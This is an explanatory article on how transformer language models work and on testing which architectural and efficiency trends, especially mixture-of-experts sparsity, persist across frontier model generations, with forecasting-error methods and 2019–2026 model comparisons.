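# Which architectural and efficiency trends in frontier AI systems persist across model generations

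## What stays the same when one AI model replaces another

A frontier AI model is one at or near the best measured general capability at the time of its release. Developers replace these models every few months, and the successor usually has a new name, size and price, but much of its construction comes from its predecessor. Almost every large language model is a transformer, a type of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* introduced in 2017, and successive models differ mostly in parts of that design. Anyone forecasting what AI systems will do or cost in two years has to know which parts and properties carry over.

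### How a transformer produces the next word

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. In the toy vocabulary of *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy*, a programming tutorial, the sentence "not all heroes wear capes" becomes 1, 0, 2, 4, 6. Suppose a model has received the first four tokens, ending with "wear" (number 4), and has to supply the fifth.

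The number 4 carries no information about meaning, so the model first looks up row 4 of a large table. That row is a list of numbers, or vector, called the token's embedding. Every later step adds to it.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer starts with attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. Three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model multiplies the query of "wear" with the key of each token so far, which yields one score per token, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

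output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where a = softmax(q·kⱼ / √d)

Here q is the query, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, and d is the length of a key. If "heroes" receives a large weight, information about heroes enters the vector for "wear". Each layer does this several times in parallel with different matrices, and each copy is called a head. A mask hides later tokens, because a model with access to "capes" during training would only learn to copy it. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software keeps them in memory in the KV cache.

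The second half of the layer is a feed-forward network, which processes the vector for "wear" separately from the other vectors. In its classic form, one matrix expands the vector to four times its length, a simple nonlinear function called the activation function transforms each number, and a second matrix shrinks the result to the original length.

Each half of the transformer block adds to the vector instead of overwriting it. Modular's *Transformer block*, a tutorial on GPT-2's code, gives the pattern as x = x + sublayer(layer_norm(x)). Normalisation first brings the numbers to a standard scale, then the sub-layer computes its output, and the model adds that output to the original vector. This addition, called the residual connection, gives the embedding an unbroken path from the first layer to the last.

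After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for each vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A good model puts a high probability on "capes". The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

### Parameters, training and the cost of a token

The numbers in the embedding table and the matrices are the model's parameters. Training adjusts them, and they then stay fixed during inference, the everyday use of the model.

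Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token at every position in a very large body of text and an algorithm adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Pretraining was the only stage for GPT-2, the 2019 model that OpenAI announced in *Better Language Models*, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. Recent models go through further stages. Beam, which the company Reflection released in October 2026, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and inspect its architecture. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, used a middle stage to extend the length of text it can handle, and then applied reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces complete attempts at a task, such as repairing a piece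 of software. A test or a judge scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Reflection generated over 100 million such attempts on about 10,500 graphics processors in four weeks. Pretraining had taken just under four weeks on 6,144 processors of the same type, so the later stage, which GPT-2 did not have, used roughly 1.7 times as much processor time. This ratio is a poor guide to the amount of arithmetic done, because the processors may run at different efficiency in the two stages.

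Researchers measure a model's computation in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Each parameter in a matrix is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to generate a token. Training takes about 6N operations per token because the backward pass adds about 4N to compute gradients for both the weights and their inputs, as *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, explains. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used the same figures, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still counts two operations per parameter in the forward pass.

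N must count only active parameters, those used to process a given token. GPT-2 uses essentially all of its parameters for every token, which gives about 3 billion operations per token. Beam is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks. Only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters are active, so it uses about 47 billion operations per token. Beam is therefore more than 300 times the size of GPT-2 but uses only about 16 times as many operations per token. The same rule puts its pretraining at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 23.4 billion active parameters × 23.8 trillion tokens).

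The rule omits the computation of attention scores, which uses no parameters and grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* estimates this at 2 × layers × context length × width operations per token. For GPT-2 at its maximum of 1,024 tokens, that adds about 5 per cent. A model with Beam's dimensions and full attention in every layer would need about 670 billion extra operations per token with a million tokens of text, about fourteen times the number the rule counts. Beam avoids most of this by restricting attention in 43 of its 52 layers to nearby tokens.

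### GPT-2 and Beam, part by part

OpenAI's announcement gives only GPT-2's total size. The layer count and width below come from LabIndex's *GPT-2*, an entry in an online catalogue of models, and they fit the total. A layer of this design holds about 12 × width² parameters, so 48 layers with a width of 1,600 hold about 1.47 billion, not counting the embedding table.

| Part | GPT-2 (2019) | Beam (2026) | Outcome |
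|---|---|---|---|
| Overall frame | 48 stacked decoder layers | 52 stacked decoder layers | Kept |
| Attention | Every head has its own keys and values | 48 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values; most layers see only 512 tokens | Kept, in a cheaper form |
| Residual path | Sub-layer output added to input | The same, with rescaling | Kept |
| Position encoding | A learned vector for each position | Rotation in local layers, nothing in global layers | Replaced |
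| Normalisation | LayerNorm before each sub-layer | RMSNorm before and after each sub-layer | Replaced |
| Activation function | GELU | SwiGLU, a gated form | Replaced |
| Feed-forward layer | One network for all tokens | 256 experts, 8 per token, in 49 layers | Replaced |
| Width | 1,600 | 5,120 | Grew 3.2 times |
| Vocabulary | 50,257 | 151,936 | Grew 3 times |
| Context window | 1,024 tokens | About 1 million tokens | Grew about 1,000 times |

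The frame in the first row is a simplified version of the 2017 transformer, which had an encoder for the input text and a decoder for the output. GPT-2 and Beam have only the decoder. The number of layers has barely changed in seven years, and the growth went into the feed-forward layers instead. Based on the dimensions in Reflection's report, Beam's experts hold about 493 billion parameters, which leaves about 8 billion for everything else.

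Reflection kept the residual path but had to tame it. Each sub-layer adds its output to the running vector, so the numbers grow with depth. If the contributions are independent and of equal size, the sum of n of them grows in proportion to √n, roughly tenfold over Beam's 104 sub-layers. Beam divides by that factor as it goes:

xₙ = √((n−1)/n) · xₙ₋₁ + √(1/n) · hₙ

where hₙ is the output of sub-layer n. The vector then keeps about the same scale throughout, and the path from embedding to output stays open.

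Position encoding has been much less stable. Attention by itself ignores word order, so GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the embedding. Sebastian Raschka's *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* traces the shift to rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Researchers proposed RoPE in 2021, and it became standard after Meta's Llama adopted it in 2023. Beam, however, uses RoPE only in the layers that attend to nearby tokens and gives its global layers no position signal.

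The changes to normalisation and activation are smaller. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by its standard deviation, while RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square, which requires less communication between processors. Normalisation came after each sub-layer in 2017, before it in GPT-2, and both before and after it in Beam. Raschka thinks the newer activation function was adopted mainly because it takes slightly less computation, and that differences in quality are often within the margin of error. He thinks more of the benefit comes from the gate in SwiGLU, a third matrix whose output is multiplied by that of the first.

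One pair of models could mislead, but OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model from 2025, has nearly the same list of replacements. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of open-weight designs, allows a wider check. Every 2026 model in it has at least some attention layers, though not every layer uses attention. In Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 69 of 93 layers use a substitute that needs less computation because it compresses earlier text into a running summary. Other entries run some layers twice, bring back a form of encoder, or split the residual path into four parallel streams. It is therefore safe to say that 2026 models still use attention, but not that they keep the plain GPT-2 stack.

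Raschka speculates that the basic architecture may have lasted because engineers move between laboratories, because nobody has shown that an alternative performs as well at scale, and because most gains probably come from data and training methods. Reflection's development process suggests a further reason. Its engineers tested each proposed change on a series of smaller models of increasing size and accepted it only if it reliably reduced the computation needed to reach the same error, treating effects under 5 per cent as noise. A better normalisation layer can pass such a test on its own, but a new architecture would have to outperform many parts that engineers have already tuned to work together.

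### Frontier models and generations

Frontier status is relative to rivals, so a model can lose it without changing. GPT-2 was a frontier model in 2019, when OpenAI reported that it had the best results yet on many language-modelling benchmarks. Beam is a weaker case because Reflection claims a place for it at the front of Western open-weight models, which is a narrower field. Most of the architectural evidence has to come from open-weight models, because the developers of the leading closed models publish little about how they are built. The gap in capability between open-weight and closed models is sometimes small. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) notes that when the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5 in February 2026, it was one point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a composite index.

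A model generation is a developer's new main release that replaces its previous one. Many releases don't meet this definition. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6 in April and a coding version in June, all with the same text architecture of 61 layers and one trillion parameters. The later two are refreshes, because the change was in their training. Kimi K3, released in July, counts as a new generation because it had 2.8 trillion parameters and a different mix of attention layers. K2.5, K2.6 and the coding version reflect a single design decision, so together they count as one piece of evidence for that design.

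Models can also become more capable without a change in architecture. Qwen3-Coder-Next, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has exactly the same architecture as the earlier Qwen3-Next and starts from its parameters, yet after further training it outperformed much larger models on coding tasks. Even when a better model has a new architecture, that does not prove the architecture caused the improvement. Raschka (2025) points out in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that data and training methods also differ between models, often without documentation.

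The main difficulty for forecasters is how quickly models are replaced. Kimi K3 came six months after K2.5, and at that rate a two-year forecast spans about four generations. By then few people will use the models on sale today, so a forecast has to rely on properties that carry over from one model to the next, rather than on a current model's benchmark scores and price. Some of the most useful are features that customers can see, since these can persist even when the underlying technology changes.

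Five such features matter most. Long context lets a model take in a large amount of text at once, such as a whole code base. Multimodal input lets it accept images, audio or video as well as text. Tool use lets it call outside programs, such as a search engine or a command line, and use the results as it continues. Adjustable reasoning is a setting that changes how much a model writes or computes before it answers. Efficiency is how much computation, memory or money a given level of performance requires.

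## How to test whether a trend persists

A forecast that long context will persist can mean three things. Feature persistence means new models still accept long inputs, direction persistence means the accepted length is still growing, and rate persistence means it is growing as fast as before. Each claim includes the one before it, so a rate claim is the easiest to refute, and it is also the one a company needs when it sets a budget.

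A trend can continue in the same direction at a very different rate. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, updated in November 2026, tracks the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. This grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anyone who predicted in 2023 that sales would keep rising was right, but if they had assumed three more years at the 2023 rate, they would have expected a 216-fold increase, compared with about 16-fold at the later rate.

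Testing such a claim takes six steps: deciding which of the three claims it is, choosing a measure and a population of models, counting the independent cases, looking for reversals, asking what would keep the trend going, and running a backtest. A backtest is a forecast made with data up to a past date and compared with what happened afterwards.

### Choosing a measure and a population

A common error at this step is to treat a specification as a measured ability. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once, and even that figure can be ambiguous. One card in Raschka's gallery of open-weight designs lists "1M reported; 262,144 in config". Another lists the model from the German company Aleph Alpha at 262,144 tokens natively and four times as many by extrapolation. The company Domyn trained its small Edge model on inputs of about a million tokens but recommends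 a quarter of that. None of these numbers shows whether the model can answer a question about something on page 900 of a document. Token limits, parameter counts and lists of accepted file types describe what the developer configured, so evidence of ability has to come from a test.

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. After that, a flat curve shows only that models can already answer the questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to avoid this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into a single score. It works out their relative difficulty from the results of models tested on several of them.

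Indexes bring a different problem because their makers revise them. Epoch AI periodically updates the results behind its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and it has replaced the statistical method it first used. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, with a rough plan to keep them there as Epoch AI added benchmarks. All other models' scores can still change between editions. If an analyst combines older scores from an old copy with newer scores from the current one, part of the trend may come from the revision. Taking the whole series from one edition avoids this. An objection in the forum post *General capability* is that distances on such a scale depend on modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ. A straight line on the ECI may therefore not correspond to equal steps in ability, even when all the scores come from one edition.

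The choice of which models to track matters as much as the choice of measure. A trend can follow the record holder, the typical new release or the model that people use most, and the three can behave differently. Records can only stay flat or improve, so a claim that they are improving is almost true by construction. The typical release can get worse on a measure because developers publish more small models. The most-used model depends on customers, who may stay with an old one for some time.

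Epoch AI's figures use several populations of models. Its estimate that training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 is based on the top five models. In its main database of over two thousand models, Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that was among the top ten in training computation at release, so the definition depends on computation rather than capability. The database also has a wider class of "notable" models, for which the citation threshold is 1,000 in Epoch AI's *AI Models* and 5,000 in the documentation. An analyst who uses that class should record which threshold applied. The choice of population can change the measured trend considerably. For example, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the figure for models without reasoning is 6.

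### Counting independent cases

The evidence for claims about architecture is mostly a count of models that have a given feature. Raschka's gallery is convenient for this because every card has the same layout. Each card lists the release date, total and active parameters, context window, attention types, layer mix and, for most models, KV cache memory per token. If a model also accepts images or sound, its card usually describes only the text part.

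The gallery is not a random sample, because Raschka picks the entries. He included one research model from November 2026 for the quality of its technical report, and many entries are far too small to be frontier models. He also corrects mistakes as he finds them, so a count from the gallery needs a date. *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* reports that he redrew one model's diagram, restored missing cards and deleted a benchmark score that he had attached to GPT-2 by mistake.

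It also needs pruning, because there are more cards than separate design decisions. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* tallies 101 cards and lists 24 with multi-head latent attention, which compresses keys and values before storing them. Raschka notes that he is counting cards, not model families. The 24 cards come from nine developers, and four of them (Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and InclusionAI) account for 18.

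Some of the repetition comes from refreshes like those of Kimi K2.5. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 has the same architecture as GLM-5, and GLM-5.2 keeps the same 744-billion-parameter core but handles long inputs in a way that takes less compute. Repetition also comes from companies reusing another company's model or architecture. Ember-1, from Fireworks, is Moonshot's Kimi K3 with extra training to shorten its reasoning, and the German-English model Soofi S uses the unmodified architecture of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. Identical parameter counts and layer mixes on two cards, as with Kimi K3 and Ember-1, are the sign of this repetition.

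Copying between developers is harder to correct for. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a small component called an indexer selects a limited number of earlier tokens, often 2,048, and the model attends only to those. Six of the 101 cards have it, from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Tencent, and the French company Mistral adopted a modified version in October 2026. That is one invention and three adoptions. The adoptions are still some evidence, since a company about to pay for a large training run has good reason to check that a borrowed design works. But they are weaker evidence than separate discoveries would be, because the adopters may have relied on the same published results.

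Alibaba's Qwen team, MiniMax and Meituan have each built their own form of sparse attention. The evidence that large models will attend to a selection of earlier tokens is therefore stronger than the evidence that DeepSeek's version will last. But the designs are not fully independent, because all three teams could read DeepSeek's work.

### Reversals and causes

Counting releases can overstate the evidence for a trend, because several releases may share one design. By April 2026, MiniMax had released M2, M2.5 and M2.7, which all had 230 billion parameters and used ordinary attention over the full text in every layer. Raschka describes M2.5 as deliberately avoiding the newer hybrids. Because the three models shared a design, they count as one piece of evidence that MiniMax was staying with full attention. MiniMax abandoned that design in June with M3, which used sparse attention in 57 of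 its 60 layers. M3's successor, released in October, uses it in all 60.

A forecaster can learn more from a reversal like this than from the absence of a feature at a company that never tried it, because MiniMax had used full attention at scale and knew its drawbacks. But a reversal counts as evidence only if the two models serve the same purpose, since a developer may leave a feature out of a small phone model and keep it in its flagship.

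The next step is to ask why the trend exists. Two old rules about technology costs show what is at stake. Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost fall by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft, makes it fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared the two on 51 products and found that they usually forecast about equally well. The reason is that cumulative production tends to grow at a steady rate. If r is its yearly growth in logarithms and ω is the change in log cost per unit of that growth, then log cost changes by

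μ = ωr

each year, and the two laws give the same prediction.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different predictions when production growth changes. Suppose cost falls by 20 per cent with every doubling of production, and production doubles every year. Both laws then predict that cost will fall by 20 per cent a year. If doubling starts to take two years, Wright's law predicts a fall of about 11 per cent a year, while Moore's law still predicts 20 per cent. A good record on past data cannot show which law is right, because past production growth was too smooth for their predictions to differ much.

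Many AI trends depend on rising spending. Epoch AI attributes most AI progress to scale and estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Four more years at that rate would multiply the cost of a training run by about 150. Epoch AI thinks the scaling trends will probably continue through 2030, but a capability trend that depends on them will slow if the money runs out, even if it has been steady so far.

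Effort may not fully explain a trend. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) presents a model in which the speed of improvement depends at least partly on technical structure, such as how strongly a product's components interact, and the level of effort is unimportant. This result comes from simulations, so it shows only that such a mechanism could produce the observed patterns. For architectural features, the most convincing cause is usually a saving available to every developer. For example, a smaller KV cache makes every long conversation cheaper to serve as long as memory is expensive.

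### Backtests and forecast error

A formula that describes the past well may still forecast badly. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used cost records for 62 technologies, each 10 to 39 years long. For a series of past dates, they fitted six formulas to the data before each date and predicted the later costs. Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the earlier data well, but its extra parameters had fitted noise, and its errors on the later data were so large and erratic that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison.

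Among the remaining formulas, differences in error between technologies were about ten times the differences between formulas. Errors also grew as forecasts reached further ahead, with the square root of the logarithmic error rising by roughly 2.5 per cent for each additional year.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large forecast errors should be if progress is a random walk with drift. In their model, y is the logarithm of a cost or performance measure. Each year it changes by a fixed drift μ plus a random shock with standard deviation s. The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes and extrapolates at that rate for τ years from the latest value.

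This forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive every year and are permanent, so after τ years they contribute a variance of s²τ. The estimated drift is also slightly off, because it is an average of only m noisy changes and has a variance of s²/m. The forecast repeats that mistake every year, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². The total is

error variance = s²(τ + τ²/m)

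For a forecast one year ahead, nearly all the error comes from new shocks. The uncertain slope contributes as much error as new shocks when τ = m, and more when τ > m.

Suppose a measure has improved threefold a year over five yearly changes, with s = 0.2 in base-10 logarithms. The central forecast for three years ahead is 3³, or 27-fold. The error variance is 0.04 × (3 + 9/5) = 0.192, so the standard deviation is about 0.44 in logarithms, or a factor of about 2.7. The one-standard-deviation range therefore runs from about 10-fold to 74-fold.

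That range is too narrow because it assumes that the forecaster knows s, which normally has to be estimated from the same five changes. Farmer and Lafond correct for this by multiplying the variance by (m−1)/(m−3), which is 2 when m = 5 and widens the factor from 2.7 to about 4.2. They then tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and beer, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead from five changes each. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs, whereas the simple formula treats each year as independent. Doubling the variance again in the example gives a factor of about 7.5 and a range from under 4-fold to about 200-fold. Even the bottom of that range is a clear improvement, so the claim about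 direction is fairly safe, but the rate remains very uncertain.

The assumed s of 0.2 may also be too low. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. For a threefold yearly gain, their two fitted curves give an s of about 0.24 or 0.37. Both figures are extrapolations, because the fastest-improving technology in the data, DNA sequencing, improved about 2.3-fold a year.

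The test itself uses some hindsight. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose improvement over the full record was not statistically significant, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Forecasters don't have the full record, so they cannot remove the trends that are about to fail, and their errors will probably be larger than those in the test.

Short records make this harder for AI. The correction for an unknown s requires more than three yearly changes, and reasoning models have existed only since September 2024. Forecasters cannot estimate an error range from a trend that young, so they have to use one from longer series or predict only the trend's direction.

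In a short record, the estimated trend also depends heavily on the start date. The average yearly change depends only on the first and last values, because everything in between cancels out. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, but it was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. A trend line starting in mid-2024 would be much steeper. A start date is easier to defend if there is a reason for it outside the data, such as the arrival of reasoning models in the case of the ECI. Even then, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which looks for a single breakpoint, acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous. A simple check is to move the start date by one model generation in each direction. If the slope changes a lot, the data support a claim about the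 trend's direction but not its rate.

Backtests of AI trends should use only data that was available at the time of the forecast. A test on context windows would use data up to a past date to predict the context windows of later models. A test on the ECI would ideally use the scores Epoch AI had published by that date, because revised scores contain information from later results.

### How far open-weight models can stand in for closed ones

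Model cards for closed models mainly cover test results and safety, and usually omit parameter counts and layer types. Information about training is also scarce, and Epoch AI has described its compute figures as much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones.

Open-weight models are reasonable evidence about closed ones where both have the same hardware constraints. Developers of closed models also have to store a KV cache and move parameters through memory, and they can read the same papers. If several developers of open-weight models have independently adopted a feature because it saves memory, closed developers probably save that memory too, but they may use a different method that outsiders don't know about.

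A company's open-weight models are limited evidence of how it designs its closed ones. Google published the weights of two Gemma 4 models on the same day in April 2026. One is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token, and the other is a mixture of experts. Neither shows which design Google uses in its closed Gemini models. Published designs are also easier to copy, so open-weight models may resemble each other more than they resemble closed frontier models.

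Evidence from open-weight models can support a claim that closed models have a feature when the feature results from a cost that both kinds of developer face. It gives weaker support to a claim about the direction of change, because closed developers may have started from a different point or already gone further. It cannot establish the rate of change or a specific number, such as the share of parameters a closed model uses per token. Prices don't establish these figures either, since they also reflect profit margins, hardware and competition. Forecasters can directly study the properties of closed models that customers can see, including context windows, accepted inputs, tool use, reasoning settings and prices.

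## How much of a model runs for each token: sparse experts and repeated layers

In a dense model, doubling the parameters roughly doubles the computation per token. A mixture of experts (MoE) such as Beam can have more parameters without a proportional increase in computation, because only a few of a layer's many small feed-forward networks, called experts, run for each token. The design predates today's chatbots. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists GShard, a 2020 transformer with over 600 billion parameters that sent each token to two experts.

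### How a token reaches its experts

A router chooses the experts. It is a small matrix that turns the token's vector into one score per expert. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and runs two per token. It picks the two highest and divides each score by their sum, which gives weights of 0.57 and 0.43. The layer's output is

y = Σₑ aₑfₑ(x) + S(x)

where x is the token's vector, the sum runs over the chosen experts, aₑ is the weight of expert e and fₑ(x) is its output. S(x) is the output of the shared experts, which process every token whatever the router chooses. Some designs leave them out.

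Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, because the experts they pick get more training and then score higher still. This wastes the other experts and slows the system down, because the experts sit on different processors and the layer has to wait for the busiest one. A common remedy is to add a bias to each expert's score, raising the bias when the expert gets too few tokens and lowering it when the expert gets too many. The bias affects only which experts are selected. In the example, a bias of 0.4 lifts the third expert from 0.3 to 0.7, ahead of the second. The layer then runs the first and third experts, but computes their weights from the original scores, which gives 0.73 and 0.27.

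DeepSeek balances the use of its experts in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) without a large training penalty, adding only a small penalty for extreme imbalance within a single text. In the first few layers, a fixed function of the token's number in the vocabulary, rather than a learned router, determines which experts run.

Kimi K3 uses the same mechanism at full size. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model's expert layers, the router scores 896 experts for each token and picks 16, and two shared experts also run. For the routed experts, one matrix shrinks the token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, and another restores the full width afterwards. Each routed expert has three matrices of 3,584 × 3,072 entries, which total about 33 million parameters. Across 92 such layers, the routed experts hold about 2.72 trillion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, and each token uses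 about 49 billion of those routed-expert parameters.

### What sparsity saves

DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. At two operations per active parameter, it needs about 98 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same size would need 3.2 trillion, about 33 times as many. These figures cover the feed-forward layers and the projections around attention, but not the computation of the attention scores.

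Sparsity saves no memory compared with a dense model of the same total size. The next token may need any of the experts, so all of them have to be kept in memory. At one byte per parameter, V4-Pro takes up 1.6 terabytes.

The saving in memory traffic depends on how many people use the model at once. V4-Pro runs 6 of 384 routed experts in a typical layer, so processing a single token requires reading only one expert in 64. But providers process tokens from many users together. If 256 tokens were routed independently and at random, they would use about 98 per cent of the layer's routed experts, with an average of four tokens per expert. The processor would then load almost the whole layer but do little arithmetic with each expert. Larger batches let providers use each loaded expert for more tokens, which favours large services over someone running the model alone.

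### The fall in active share

The active share is the fraction of a model's parameters used for one token. The table gives it for ten large or prominent models. The totals for Mixtral and Llama 4 Maverick come from Mistral's and Meta's announcements, and those for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 come from Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). The 2026 figures come from Raschka's gallery.

| Release | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
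|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 28% |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
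| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| October 2026 | Meta's large open-weight model | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5.1% |
| October 2026 | Mistral's large open-weight model | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 5.2% |
| November 2026 | Tencent Hy4 | 770 billion | 49 billion | 6.4% |

The active share fell fivefold in the year between Mixtral and DeepSeek V3. Extrapolating from that fall in January 2025 would have predicted a share of about 1.1 per cent by the end of the year and 0.25 per cent by November 2026. The lowest share among the large 2026 models in the gallery is 2.9 per cent, more than ten times the November forecast, so the rate claim fails. It had little support to begin with because it rested on two models of very different size from different companies.

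The claim about direction is only slightly better supported. The lowest active share fell once more, to 3.1 per cent with Kimi K2 in July 2025, and has hardly changed since. The gallery has 18 designs from 2026 with at least 500 billion parameters and a stated active count, counting refreshes and derivatives only once. Seventeen activate between 2.9 and 6.4 per cent of their parameters for each token, and NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter model is the outlier at 10 per cent. The median is 4.8 per cent for the six designs released by June and 4.4 per cent for the twelve released since, a small difference given the spread.

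From one model to the next, the share of parameters used for each token has also fallen at some developers and risen at others. It fell from 5.5 to 3.1 per cent in DeepSeek's flagship, but rose from 4.3 per cent in MiniMax's M2 series to 5.4 per cent in M3, and from 3.1 to 3.7 per cent in Moonshot's models. The overall decline therefore largely ended in 2025, with the share at roughly 3 to 6 per cent.

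Moonshot's models also show why the measure of sparsity has to be chosen before comparing models. Kimi K2 runs 8 of its 384 routed experts for each token, or one in 48, and K3 runs one in 56. K3 is sparser by that measure, and Moonshot describes it that way, yet it uses a larger share of its total parameters for each token. This is because routed experts make up less of its active parameters, about 47 per cent compared with 65 per cent in K2, based on the published dimensions. The rest is mostly attention and shared experts, which run for every token.

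Only the claim about the use of mixture of experts holds up fully. Every 2026 design in the gallery with more than 33 billion parameters is a mixture of experts, including models from Chinese, American, European and Korean developers.

### Why developers stopped near 3 per cent

In Moonshot's experiments for *Kimi K2*, model quality kept improving as models ran a smaller share of their experts. Moonshot trained a series of small models that all ran eight routed experts per token but chose them from pools of different sizes. A larger pool always gave a lower loss, the error in predicting the next token. To reach the same loss, models that ran one expert in 8 needed 1.69 times as much computation as models that ran one in 48. Models that ran one in 16 needed 1.39 times as much, and models that ran one in 32 needed 1.15 times as much.

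Each doubling of the pool of experts, from 8 to 16 times the active number and from 16 to 32, cut the computation by about 18 per cent but nearly doubled the memory the experts take up. Moonshot also tested a ratio of 64 but chose 48 because greater sparsity makes the infrastructure more complex. The test runs used around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations, while K2's pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴, so the exact savings may not hold at that scale.

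Researchers at Ant Group found the same pattern in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). At every computing budget they tried, the loss was lowest when 0.8 per cent of experts were active, the smallest share in the study. The advantage of sparse models also grew with the budget.

Both studies kept the computation per token fixed and let the total number of parameters grow. The answer changes when the total is fixed, because greater sparsity then means using fewer parameters for each token. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that in this case there is a best level of sparsity, which depends on the total. The two studies' setup fits a developer with unlimited memory, while one who has to fit a model onto given hardware is closer to the fixed-total case.

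*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), from a team at Amazon, combines a formula for loss, fitted to models with up to 79 billion parameters, with an estimate of how fast a real cluster trains each design. When the team counted only arithmetic, the best design was always the sparsest one in the data, with 1.5 per cent of parameters active. On four servers with NVIDIA B200 processors and a limit of five days, designs with less than 4 per cent active ran too inefficiently to finish the planned training, and the best design that fitted the cluster had a lower predicted loss than the sparsest one. Developers use a share close to 4 per cent, but that may be a coincidence, since their clusters are far larger.

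Much of the inefficiency comes from communication. The vector for each token has to travel to the processors that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) cites reports from DeepSeek and StepFun that this overhead sets a practical lower limit on the share of active experts. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated Kimi K3 under 192 combinations of network and software settings, and communication took up 89 per cent of the time on average. That average includes bad configurations, and the fastest configuration finished in less than a fifth of the mean time, so a well-run service should do better. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's model team, recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators with fast links between them.

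Very sparse models are also harder to train. With a batch of B tokens and a share κ of experts active, each expert processes only about κB tokens, while attention processes all B. Kimi calls routing and optimisation "first-order challenges" at K3's sparsity. Instead of adjusting the biases gradually, as is usual, the team used a method that computes the allocation directly from the distribution of router scores.

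These limits can change. Halving the vector before it reaches the experts, as K3 does, halves both the data that has to be sent and the size of each expert. *LatentMoE* (2026) showed that this saving can be used to add more experts without raising the cost of running the model. Meta's 816-billion-parameter model, several NVIDIA models and Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash all use a version of this method. Faster links between processors would also help, so the active share could start falling again. It is reasonable to forecast that the share will stay between 3 and 6 per cent for the next generation or two, but this assumes that communication and memory will limit models about as much, relative to arithmetic, as they do now.

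### Closed models and small dense models

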